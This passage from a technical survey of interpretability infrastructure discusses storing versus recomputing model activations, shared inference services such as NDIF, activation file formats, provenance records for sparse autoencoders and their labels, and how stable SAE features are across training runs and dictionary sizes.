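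Other tools bring similar gains to researchers who don't want to build their own. Lin reports that interp-engine, the software that runs Neuronpedia's models, processes more than 40 times as much text as Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gain was about sevenfold in a demonstration with a Jacobian lens, so the benefit depends on the task. The open-source tool *vLLM-Lens* was 8 times as fast as Transformers and almost 45 times as fast as TransformerLens at recording one layer of a model with 30 billion parameters. Its developers ran this test on the computers they had tuned it for, which may have inflated the result. Recording slowed the server by only about 20%.

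This speedup doesn't add to Goodfire's, since Goodfire already had a fast server. It also helps little with building a store. Tilde Research tried faster servers for Activault and saw no real gain in total time, because the model produced activations much faster than they could be uploaded. The speedup most helps people who use activations immediately and discard them. With *vLLM-Lens*, for example, testing three lie-detecting probes on 371 conversations took four and a half minutes for Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-parameter model. The test used 16 GPUs, so it needed little more than one GPU-hour, which is too little computation to justify keeping terabytes of files.

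### Sharing the running model

However, few academics have access to 16 high-end GPUs, even for five minutes. A shared inference service lets them use a model that someone else keeps running. The main one is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed by Northeastern University with a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes how the service works with NNsight, the library researchers use to write their experiments.

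In most interpretability code, the experiment and the model run in the same program on the same machine. NNsight separates them by turning the experiment into an intervention graph, a list of operations that specifies which numbers to take from the model, what to do with them and where to put the results.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define this precisely. A model is a graph in which values $V$ and operations $A$ alternate, and an experiment is a small graph of its own, with values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of links connect them:

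$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the experiment's operations, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry the results back into the model's operations. An intervention cannot read a value that depends on the change it makes, because the computation would then be circular.

One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". The experiment sets three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token, and the model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". With NNsight, this takes three lines of code. When the researcher asks for remote execution, the following happens:

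1. NNsight records the lines as an intervention graph without running them. It can already catch some mistakes at this stage, such as two lists of different lengths.
2. It converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the machines that hold the model.
3. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the model's weights.
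4. The model processes the sentence. When it gets to layer 16, the server changes the three neurons, and the remaining layers work with the new values.
5. The server collects the results that the researcher asked to save and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them.

Many people can use one copy of the model this way, because the changes last only for the request that contains them. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run any code inside the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes sharing unsafe, so every user needs a separate copy.

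The speed test used activation patching, a standard experiment that replaces an activation from one prompt with the activation from another to see whether the output changes. It covered 32 prompts in models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. On a researcher's own machines, the time to load the model grew almost in proportion to its size. NDIF already had the models loaded and added a roughly constant communication delay. Remote execution was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more, so it makes more sense to run smaller models locally.

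They also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast when users wanted only the model's output. NDIF was much faster for patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then sent back. NDIF runs the whole experiment on the server and needs to return only a result, such as the difference between two words' scores. A researcher who uses NDIF this way avoids most of the storage and downloading described above.

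The approach has drawbacks. vLLM-Lens's developers found intervention graphs hard to debug and measured a version of NNsight as about ten times slower than their tool on one GPU, although a newer version in development had closed that gap. The service can also offer only the models it has room for. NDIF runs on one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six with four older A40s each. In 2026 it listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". The biggest machine has enough memory for either of the last two but probably not both at once, which would explain why users have to request them. All four models came out in January 2025 or earlier.

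NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or library and more than 1,200 members in its online community. Besides finished language models, it can load image generators on request, as well as checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of the publicly funded computers need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States, but anyone can install the software for free.

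### A European trial

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did install it. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on their six-week trial with eight 48-gigabyte A6000 GPUs. The group gave free access to 16 researchers, chosen from 29 applicants. Use grew from a few requests a day in May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. The service stayed up, although models sometimes froze and some experiments stopped partway.

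The trial shows how much capacity a small service can waste. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs about half a gigabyte of memory, had a 48-gigabyte card to itself. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters took two cards and one with 70 billion took the other five. The group also tried a university supercomputer, but such machines give each user a fixed period of computing time, which doesn't suit a service that has to be available all day.

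Downloads were a problem here too, with some participants waiting up to half an hour for their activations. They asked for compressed results and for a way to combine several steps in one request, such as picking out the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. Both would reduce the amount of data to send. The service also had no built-in way to train dictionaries, so researchers had to download the activations first.

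About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time. Another third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Few participants responded, possibly as few as six given these proportions, so the feedback is a decent sign that such a service is useful but doesn't show much more. Heithoff and colleagues planned to keep the server running for selected users and were negotiating for access to a larger cluster.

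### Questions that a recording can't answer

A running model also lets researchers change activations and measure the effects on later layers, which stored files alone do not. For example, a store might contain the values of the three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for "The truth is the", along with the activations of all later layers. Those later activations were computed with the neurons at their normal values. If a researcher sets the neurons to 10, every later layer receives different input, and computing the new activations requires the model's weights.

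Suppose two neurons, A and B, have the same value on every token in a store, and the score for the word "truth" always equals that value too. The model might compute the score from A, from B, or from the average of both. The recordings fit all three possibilities equally well, and adding more of the same kind of text won't distinguish them. Running the model with A set to zero will, because the score would drop to zero in the first case, stay the same in the second, and fall by half in the third.

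Neuroscientists also face this problem. They can record from a brain area while an animal does a task, but to find out whether the task depends on that area, they have to damage it or switch its cells on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics. *NDIF*, an abstract for a 2026 neuroscience conference, compares NNsight experiments to these methods. Changing a neuron in a language model, however, takes a fraction of a second and does no lasting harm.

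A store can hold the results of past experiments, as the Neuron Persona Library does, but each reply in that library covers only one prompt and one neuron. A researcher may want to try any of the about 105 billion pairs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with any text. Stored files only cover the experiments that their makers thought to run.

Recorded activations are enough for work that doesn't change anything inside the model, such as training a dictionary or searching for texts that activate a particular latent. Researchers can also use them to skip part of the computation in an experiment. With the residual stream from layer 16 for every token, they could start the model halfway through, but they would still need the weights of the later layers.

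### When recordings are still worth keeping

Storing activations makes the most sense for a layer that many people want to study. By the estimate above, six groups a year would justify keeping Goodfire's data on Amazon if they compute in the region where it is stored. Research on SAEs has concentrated on a few models, so some layers of Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B may well attract that many users. But these models are small and cheap to run again. Storing a large model's activations would save each user more money, but large models have fewer users.

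Outsiders can't recompute the activations of a model whose weights are secret. NDIF can't offer GPT or Claude models, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They argue that companies could run a similar service without giving away the weights, and encourage them to do so. Until that happens, outsiders could study such a model's activations only if the company released recordings of them, and it is unclear whether a company could do so safely.

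Models can also become unavailable. An open model can be run only as long as someone keeps the weights and the software still works. A model offered only through a company's own service is gone when the company withdraws it. Even a shared service has to drop old models to make room for new ones, and the Ansbach group swapped some of theirs during a six-week trial. A researcher who later doubts a published finding about a model that is no longer available could check only what the original team recorded.

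Another reason to store activations is that running the model again may not reproduce them exactly, even when everyone has the weights. Different hardware or differently arranged batches can change them slightly. These differences usually don't matter, but they can change a model's replies when it is pushed strongly, as they did in the Neuron Persona Library. Software errors can also cause differences. While checking interp-engine on more than 50 models, Lin found wrong outputs in several other tools and helped correct them. Someone who repeats an old experiment with a corrected tool may get a different result without knowing why.

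A small recording would be enough to catch such problems. The activations for one thousand tokens at all 126 hook points of Gemma 2 9B take up 1.8 gigabytes, which would cost a few cents a month to store. Anyone who wants to recompute the rest could first compare their own activations for these tokens with the recorded ones, to check whether they are running the same model in the same way.

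## What format and what record of origin does a shared file need?

To compare a new run with a recording, a researcher must know which model, text, hook point and settings produced the recording. An activation file on its own contains only numbers, with no record of where they came from. Two existing formats handle this problem differently.

### Finding one activation in a large file

The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University develops saev, a tool that trains SAEs, mostly on models that process images. These models cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, sometimes with an extra token called CLS for the picture as a whole. Under OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol*, each set of activations has its own folder. Files with names like `acts000000.bin` contain the activations as raw numbers, and `shards.json` lists these files and how many pictures each one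 covers. An optional file holds labels for the patches. The settings are in `metadata.json`:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `family`, `ckpt` | type of model and name of its checkpoint |
| `layers` | layers whose residual stream the tool recorded |
| `patches_per_ex`, `cls_token` | patches per picture, and whether a CLS token comes first |
| `d_model` | numbers per activation |
| `n_ex` | number of pictures |
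| `patches_per_shard` | most activations allowed in one file |
| `data`, `dataset` | description of the picture collection, and its full path on disk |
| `dtype`, `protocol` | number type (always float32) and version of the format |

The format treats the whole collection as one array with four axes, in the order example, layer, token, dimension. It splits the array along the first axis into files called shards, so all the activations for one picture stay in the same shard. By default, a shard holds about 2.4 million activations, or roughly 10 gigabytes if each activation has 1,024 numbers.

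Because the order is fixed, a program can calculate where any activation is. Suppose a model has 256 patches and a CLS token per picture, so $T = 257$, and the tool recorded layers 6, 12 and 18, so $L = 3$. Each activation has $D = 1{,}024$ numbers of four bytes. The number of pictures per shard is

$$S = \left\lfloor \frac{2{,}400{,}000}{T \times L} \right\rfloor = 3{,}112$$

To find picture 10,000 at layer 12 for token 5, counting from 0, the program divides 10,000 by 3,112 and gets 3 with a remainder of 664. It opens `acts000003.bin` and looks for picture 664 there. Layer 12 is at position 1 in the list of layers, so the activation starts at byte

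$$(664 \times L \times T + 1 \times T + 5) \times D \times 4 = 2{,}097{,}995{,}776$$

and the program reads the next 4,096 bytes.

The numbers are useless if the metadata is wrong. If `cls_token` were wrongly set to false, $T$ would be 256, and the same calculation would return a normal-looking activation for an unrelated patch, from picture 9,997 at layer 18.

The layout suits pictures because they all have the same number of patches. The protocol is meant for language models too, but text passages vary in length, so users would have to cut or pad them to a common length. The metadata also has no field for a tokenizer.

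### Does the hash identify the data?

saev names each folder with a hash, a code that a standard function called SHA-256 computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. OSU NLP Group calls this a content hash and intends it to be the same for identical configurations and different for all others. But the function's input is the metadata, and the activations themselves play no part.

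Suppose two universities run the same model with the same settings on identical copies of an image dataset. One keeps its copy in `/scratch/lab-a/pictures` and the other in `/data/pictures`. Their activations match, but the `dataset` field contains the full path, so the hashes differ. A shared store would keep both sets without detecting the duplicate.

The opposite problem occurs when a developer corrects a model's weights and publishes them under the old name. `ckpt` and the hash stay the same, so saev would treat the old activations as if they came from the new weights. The hash also stays the same if someone edits the pictures without changing how many there are, or if a disk error damages a shard.

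None of this matters much for saev's own purpose, because saev was designed for the disks of one supercomputer center, where paths rarely change and the main danger is mixing up runs with different settings. A public store would need a hash of the recipe, covering exact versions of the model and input but no local paths, and a checksum of each data file to detect damage. Recomputed activations would have to be compared within a tolerance rather than by checksum, since different hardware gives slightly different numbers.

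### Keeping the text with the activations

Activault, the storage tool described earlier, gives each run a folder and each hook point a folder inside it:

```
run_name/
  cfg.json              settings and model
  hook_name/
    metadata.json       shape and number type
    statistics.json     running statistics
    {uuid}--{n}.pt      activations and tokens
```

Tilde Research's sample file for Llama 3.3 70B has 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, with 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations take up 1.1 gigabytes. The file also includes token IDs, which add about half a megabyte. With these IDs and the model's tokenizer, users can recover the text and see which words activated a latent, which automatic labeling requires. Without the IDs, someone would have to run the model again. saev links to the original images by file path, so the links work only on systems that have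 the images at those paths.

Activault also computes the mean, standard deviation and norm (length) of the activations as it collects them. Someone training a dictionary can use these statistics to normalize the data without reading all of it first. They can also reveal errors, such as when a researcher runs the model on a few thousand tokens and gets an average norm ten times the stored one. A separate command checks a file for missing or infinite values.

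Activault's format leaves some gaps in the record of a file's origin. The `data_key` setting selects the text, but Activault's code defines what each key means, and that code can change. The inspection command shows the model's name but not its version.

The sample also shows how easily a name can be misread. Its folder name ends in `mlp.post`, which resembles `mlp.hook_post`, the TransformerLens name for the MLP's neuron activations. Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 neurons per layer, but the file has 8,192 numbers per token, the width of the residual stream. The folder must therefore contain the MLP's output.

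### One place, several names

Each interpretability library has its own names for places in a model. These all refer to the residual stream leaving layer 5, counting from 0:

| Software | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | output of `transformer.h.5` | output of `model.layers.5` |
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | the same |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | the same |
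| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` | the same |
| interp-engine | `resid_post` at layer 5 | the same |

The residual stream that leaves layer 5 also enters layer 6, so `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` is another name for the same activations. Two dictionaries whose records list different hook points may therefore describe the same activations.

Transformers leaves the naming to whoever writes the code for each model. nnterp, a small library built on NNsight, translates these names into a common set for more than 50 model variants. It must also handle changes in what a layer returns. Until version 4.54 of Transformers, layers in Llama and Qwen models returned a short list with the activations as its first item, so researchers' programs took the first item. The new version returned the activations directly, so the same programs got only the activations of the first text in the batch. In *nnterp*, Dumas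 (2025) reports that this caused silent errors in many experiments. nnterp caught the change on the first day because it tests every model it loads, for example by checking the shapes of the outputs and whether an intervention changes the result.

TransformerLens changed its own names in April 2026. The old ones still work as aliases, but Larson (2026) says in *TransformerLens 3.0* that version 4 may remove them, which could make a file that gives only an old name harder to use. The new documentation, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, also mistakenly lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as what attention adds to the stream. In GPT-2 small both have 768 numbers per token, so checking the shape wouldn't reveal a mix-up.

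The same hook name can refer to different places in different models. In TransformerLens' compatibility mode, which imitates the older version, `hook_attn_in` normally reads the stream before normalization, but in OLMo 2 and some other models that normalize at a different point, it reads the stream after attention, according to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*.

Lin's interp-engine is the newest attempt at a common standard. Its 34 hook points apply to all the architectures it supports, including models with several parallel residual streams. Lin also provides diagrams showing where each point is and how the engine derives it, because a name alone doesn't identify the point in cases like OLMo 2. But the standard is new. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia was using NNsight and nnterp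 for several models in January 2026. By the end of August, it was running all its production work on interp-engine. A file meant to last should therefore give the library and its version next to the hook point, plus a sentence explaining in plain words what the numbers are.

Leaving names out is worse. An example on GitHub for another SAE library matches SAEs to activations only by their order in two lists. The list of activations from Transformers starts with the residual stream before the first layer. If the list of SAEs starts with the output of the first layer, every SAE receives activations from one layer too early, and the program raises no error.

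### Mismatches that raise no error

A dictionary accepts any list of numbers of the right length, so most mistakes in preparing activations produce wrong results without an error message. Normalization is a common source of these mistakes. Raw activations vary greatly in size from layer to layer, so before training each SAE, Lieberum and colleagues divided its activations by a fixed number that made their mean squared norm 1. Anyone who uses a dictionary trained this way has to divide by the same number, unless its makers have already adjusted the parameters to work with raw activations.

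Take the five-latent dictionary from the earlier example, and suppose its makers trained it on activations divided by 4. The raw activation is (5.2, 6.0, 4.0), and dividing it by 4 gives the (1.3, 1.5, 1.0) used before. These are the results with correct and incorrect scaling, converted back to raw units:

| What the user does | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 4 | 3 and 4 | (4.752, 6.336, 4.0) | 0.31 |
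| Forgets to divide | all five | (10.4, 12.0, 4.0) | 63.04 |
| Divides by 4 twice | none | (0, 0, 0) | 79.04 |

Without the division, every latent's input is four times its correct value. Even latent 5, which should be at 0.14, reaches 0.56 and exceeds its threshold of 0.50. With two divisions, latent 4 falls from 1.98 to 0.495, just below its threshold. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the second row that the dictionary isn't sparse, or from the third that it has no latent for the concept.

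Lieberum and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling their SAEs after training so that they accept raw activations. In the example, this means multiplying the thresholds by 4, along with the biases if there were any. Latents 3 and 4 then activate at 4.00 and 7.92 instead of 1.00 and 1.98. Someone who still divides the activations by 4 gets no active latents. Activation values stored before and after the rescaling aren't comparable, because they differ by a factor of 4.

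The biases can cause a similar error. During training, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the decoder's bias from each activation before encoding it. They then built the subtraction into the encoder's own bias, using

$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}})$$

Someone who subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ again shifts the input of every latent, which can push some across their thresholds.

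Start-of-text tokens matter because their activations can be far larger than others. Suppose a start token has 30 times the norm of every other token, and passages have 128 tokens each. Including it raises the mean squared norm from 1 to (127 + 900) / 128, or about 8. Dividing by the square root of that figure would make all the other activations 2.8 times too small. Lieberum and colleagues left out start, end and padding tokens. Some other SAEs were trained on activations from text with no start token. Its absence also changes the activations of later tokens, because they can't attend to it. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) include a fix for a case in which the option to add a start token didn't work.

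Number precision is usually less of a problem. Lieberum and colleagues trained with four-byte numbers and found a negligible difference when they ran the models and SAEs with two-byte ones (bfloat16). Training is more sensitive, and SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* warns that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, for unknown reasons. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many MLPs, are also more sensitive, because a tiny error can send a token to different MLPs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights of such models unprocessed to limit these errors.

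How a library processes a model's weights is also a hidden setting. By default, older versions of TransformerLens altered the weights on loading to make them easier to analyze, for example by making each layer's contribution to the residual stream average zero. GPT-2 removes the average at its next normalization step, so its predictions stay the same. Its activations change, though, and a researcher who checks only the predictions won't notice. Version 3 leaves the weights alone unless users ask for the old processing. A dictionary trained under the old default can therefore receive different activations from the same model and hook point under the new one.

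### SAELens as the standard in practice

The configuration files of SAELens, the most widely supported library for training and loading SAEs, have fields for most of these settings. Its developers belong to the same organization as Neuronpedia's. Each SAE usually has a folder with `cfg.json` for the settings and `sae_weights.safetensors` for the parameters. Some folders also have a file recording how often each latent activates.

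SAELens also maintains a list of pretrained SAEs. According to SAELens, a user can load any of them by giving the name of the release, such as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, and the name of the SAE, such as `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. The library can load other SAEs from Hugging Face if they were made with SAELens, and people outside the project can write converters for other formats.

People publish SAEs in the SAELens format, although no committee adopted it as a standard. McDougall and colleagues give SAELens commands for loading Gemma Scope 2, and dams2005 packaged an independent release, *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, in the same way. Researchers have a reason to fill in the settings, because more people will use an SAE that the library can load immediately.

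A configuration file on Hugging Face for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small gives the hook point, the training text, the seed (the number that starts the random choices in training), the number type and whether each passage began with a start token. It also shows that the SAE learned its 46,080 latents from only 2 million tokens, a two-thousandth of what Lieberum and colleagues used for their smallest dictionaries. That small amount of training data alone would make most people cautious about the SAE. But the file doesn't include the model version, the commit of the training code (which identifies the exact state of the code) or a license. It also lacks a setting for weight processing, so readers have to guess which version of TransformerLens its maker used and what that version did by default.

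The format has changed too. Version 6 of SAELens removed or renamed more than a dozen settings, with the stated aim of clearing out confusing leftovers. Users who load older SAEs depend on the library to convert them correctly, and a September 2025 release fixed the conversion of one older type. jbloom re-uploaded a set of SAEs as *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted* so that users wouldn't need old code to load them. The central list can also contain errors. According to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog, it gave the wrong width for some Llama Scope SAEs.

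Some entries are correct but incomplete. The word "canonical" in the example above stands for one of several SAEs that differ in sparsity, so the name alone doesn't directly identify which one a paper used. SAELens also saves SAEs trained with the BatchTopK method as JumpReLU SAEs, because BatchTopK needs a whole batch of text to decide which latents are active. This is convenient for users, but the saved architecture then differs from the one used in training, so a record needs to include both.

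Uploaders don't have to use the format. Hugging Face's *SAE*, an upload for GPT-2, gives its location only as "layer 7", which could mean the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. It does report that an average of 4,412 of the 6,144 latents are active, so readers can see that it isn't sparse. seonglae's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* puts the settings in folder names. Each of the six names lists the model, the hook point, the number of latents, the training text and several unexplained numbers. One of these numbers is 49 in three names and 42 in the other three, so it is probably the seed.

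### What Neuronpedia's pages record

Neuronpedia's best records are for the methods that produce labels. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes one such method, gives settings such as showing the explainer model 24 tokens around the strongest activation, and links to the exact lines of code in a commit that later edits can't change. Neuronpedia also records which model wrote each label.

The name of the model that wrote each label is worth keeping because different models can describe the same latent differently. For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". Neuronpedia shows the same excerpt for both labels, a passage from a medical study that contains the word "non-consecutively". A label by OpenAI's o3 begins with "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS", which seems to be part of its instructions. With the model and prompt on record, Neuronpedia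 could find and replace all labels with the same fault.

The pages for individual latents are less consistent:

| Page | Field for the location | Number type | Training text listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Neuronpedia) | Hook Point | `torch.float32` | OpenWebText |
| Gemma 2 9B (Neuronpedia) | Hook Name | `float32` | the Pile, uncopyrighted part |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Neuronpedia) | Hook Name | `bfloat16` | SlimPajama |
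| Pythia 70M (Neuronpedia) | Hook Name | `torch.float32` | the Pile, deduplicated |

People can see that "Hook Point" and "Hook Name" mean the same thing, but a program that searches thousands of records needs an explicit mapping between them. The Pythia page has "MLP Post" in its heading but lists `hook_mlp_out` as its hook point, and these are different places in TransformerLens. None of the four pages shows the model's version, the seed, the number of training tokens, the code commit or a license, though some of this may be available in the original release. Neuronpedia's *llama3.1-8b · 1-llamascope-res-131k* has no settings, only the message "No Configuration Found".

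Neuronpedia lists the wrong training text for Gemma Scope. It names the Pile, a public text collection, for both the Gemma 2 9B dictionary in the table and the layer-12 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs on the unpublished Gemma text mentioned earlier, and when they tested the SAEs on the Pile, they noted that it was a different dataset from the training text.

Most likely, a person or program copied the name of the dataset used to make the feature records into the field for the training dataset. Neuronpedia has separate fields for the two, and on the Pythia page they correctly differ. A researcher who trusted the Gemma page might train a new SAE on the Pile and then blame the seed or the method for differences caused by the training data. The correct entry would be "not public", so a standard record has to allow that value.

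The same Gemma page lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU, which keeps every positive number. With ReLU, all five latents in the earlier example would be active, even with the right scaling. SAELens presumably uses the architecture entry to choose the function, but someone who rebuilt the SAE from the page could easily choose the wrong one.

Neuronpedia's identifiers don't include a version. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the pattern as model, layer, description and author, as in `GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB`. If the author uploads a corrected SAE under the same identifier, older papers that cite it will appear to refer to the new one. Hugging Face already assigns a commit to every upload, so adding the commit to the identifier would take almost no work.

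### What a record of origin should contain

Activations, dictionaries and labels need different records, although each can link to the one before it instead of repeating everything:

| | Activations | Dictionary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from | model and tokenizer, with commits | activation record, number of tokens used | dictionary version, examples shown |
| Text | collection, version, token codes, start-token rule | order or shuffling of the tokens | text behind the examples |
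| Method | hook point and its meaning, library version, weight processing, number type | training method, final architecture, seed, scaling and biases | explainer model with version, prompt, settings |
| Code | commit | commit | commit |
| Check | checksum, statistics | checksum, test input with expected result | score and how it was computed |
| Terms | license | license | license |

The record should include the random seed because it can change which latents an SAE learns. A label's score is hard to interpret without the test that produced it, since some tests are much easier than others. Each object also needs its own license entry. For example, Google released the Gemma Scope dictionaries under a standard Creative Commons license but the Gemma 2 models under custom terms.

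The program that trains a dictionary could automatically record much of this information, including the seed, the library versions and the commit of its own code. Errors get into handwritten text more easily. McDougall and colleagues' page for the SAEs of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters lists the 270-million-parameter model as their source in one place, probably because someone reused the text from another page. Software could also reject an upload with missing fields, as validators for neuroscience data formats do.

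A minimal record for a dictionary and one of its labels might look like this. The commits, checksum and measured values are invented:

```json
{
  "id": "example-lab/gpt2-layer6-sae",
  "version": "1.0",
  "license": "CC-BY-4.0",
  "activations": {
    "model": "openai-community/gpt2",
    "model_commit": "3f9c2ab",
    "hook_point": "blocks.6.hook_in",
    "library": "TransformerLens 3.0",
    "meaning": "residual stream entering layer 6, from 0",
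    "weight_processing": "none",
    "text": "Skylion007/openwebtext",
    "text_commit": "b81d04e",
    "context_size": 128,
    "start_token": "added, but excluded from training",
    "number_type": "float32"
  },
  "dictionary": {
    "trained_as": "batchtopk",
    "saved_as": "jumprelu",
    "latents": 24576,
    "training_tokens": 500000000,
    "seed": 42,
    "code_commit": "77e1c5d",
    "input_scaling": "folded into parameters",
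    "decoder_bias": "folded into encoder bias",
    "sha256": "9ad24c...",
    "test": {
      "text": "The quick brown fox",
      "token": "fox",
      "strongest_latents": {"1204": 3.71, "8830": 1.96},
      "tolerance": 0.02
    }
  },
  "labels": {
    "1204": {
      "label": "names of wild animals",
      "explainer": "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18",
      "prompt_commit": "e02b9f4",
      "score": 0.81,
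      "score_method": "accuracy against random text"
    }
  }
}
```

The record is less than two kilobytes, compared with about 150 megabytes for the dictionary. The most useful part of the record may be the test, which neither SAELens' configuration files nor Neuronpedia's pages include. Before using the dictionary, a program could run GPT-2 on the four words and compare the values of the two strongest latents with the expected ones. A forgotten start token, a second division or the wrong hook point would probably change the latents' values by much more than 0.02, so the user would discover the mistake before the experiment.

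## Are features and labels stable enough to serve as reference data?

A checksum and a test input can confirm that a researcher has the right dictionary and is running it correctly. These checks can't show whether a second training run would find the same latents or whether the labels are accurate, both of which matter to anyone who cites a latent as reference data.

### Training the same dictionary twice

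Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random seed, and checked which latents the SAEs shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, they found a counterpart for only 30% of the latents. They saw the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. It was worse for newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, than for older ReLU SAEs.

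A stored dictionary doesn't change, so other people can check a claim about latent 4671 in a particular file. But the file isn't a reliable list of all the model's concepts. If a researcher finds no latent about deception in it, a dictionary trained on the same model with a different seed might still contain one.

Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can disagree about which latents are active, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Take the five-latent dictionary from the first section, ignore its thresholds, and let the activation be $x = (1.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$. Two encodings reconstruct it perfectly:

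| Encoding | Active latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at 1.4 and 2 at 0.2 | 1.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.4, 0.2, 0) |
| B | 4 at 1.0 and 5 at 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (1.4, 0.2, 0) |

Encodings A and B both use two latents, so the loss is the same. This token would become an example in the records of latents 1 and 2 under encoding A, but in those of latents 4 and 5 under encoding B. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any trained encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

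They also give a condition that rules it out. Let $D$ be the dictionary and $z$ a list of latent values, most of them zero. The condition is

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for some small $\delta$. In words, a combination of a few latents must have about the same length before and after decoding. Subtracting encoding B from encoding A gives $z = (1.4,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ -1,\ -1)$, which has a squared length of 4. But both encodings decode to the same activation, so $Dz$ is zero and the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1. Nobody can check all combinations of latents in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only those that come up when they compare pairs of real encodings. If these pass and the data are varied enough, the encodings are nearly unique.

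Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE (iSAE) is a modified TopK SAE. Latents in a standard SAE can't be negative, so dictionaries often contain two that point in opposite directions. An iSAE can use one latent for both directions because its latents can take either sign. Its dictionaries were more stable between runs than those of standard TopK SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately. "Identifiable" means only that separate runs agree, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Nelson and colleagues call this a prerequisite for finding the concepts a model really uses, since runs that disagree can't all be right. Agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are the right ones, because every run could produce the same error. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope predate iSAEs, so a repository of existing dictionaries would mostly hold the less stable kind.

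### Does a larger dictionary contain the smaller one?

Laboratories often publish dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer. A store could keep only the largest if the larger dictionaries just added latents to the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Some latents from a large SAE improved the reconstruction when moved into a small one, so the small SAE had missed something. They then trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that many of those latents split into parts. According to the abstract, a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

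Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs may still be useful, and that researchers could choose whichever size suits their task. If the right size depends on the task, a reference store would have no principled way to pick one SAE as the standard for a layer.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, a well-trained SAE finds the most common ones first. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree without a sidewalk. Separate words for trees and sidewalks soon become more efficient, and a similar pressure pushes SAEs to learn separate features.

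A test of the theory used SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, usually found no shared directions across collections, and the shared portion never exceeded 15%. Some broad latents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones.

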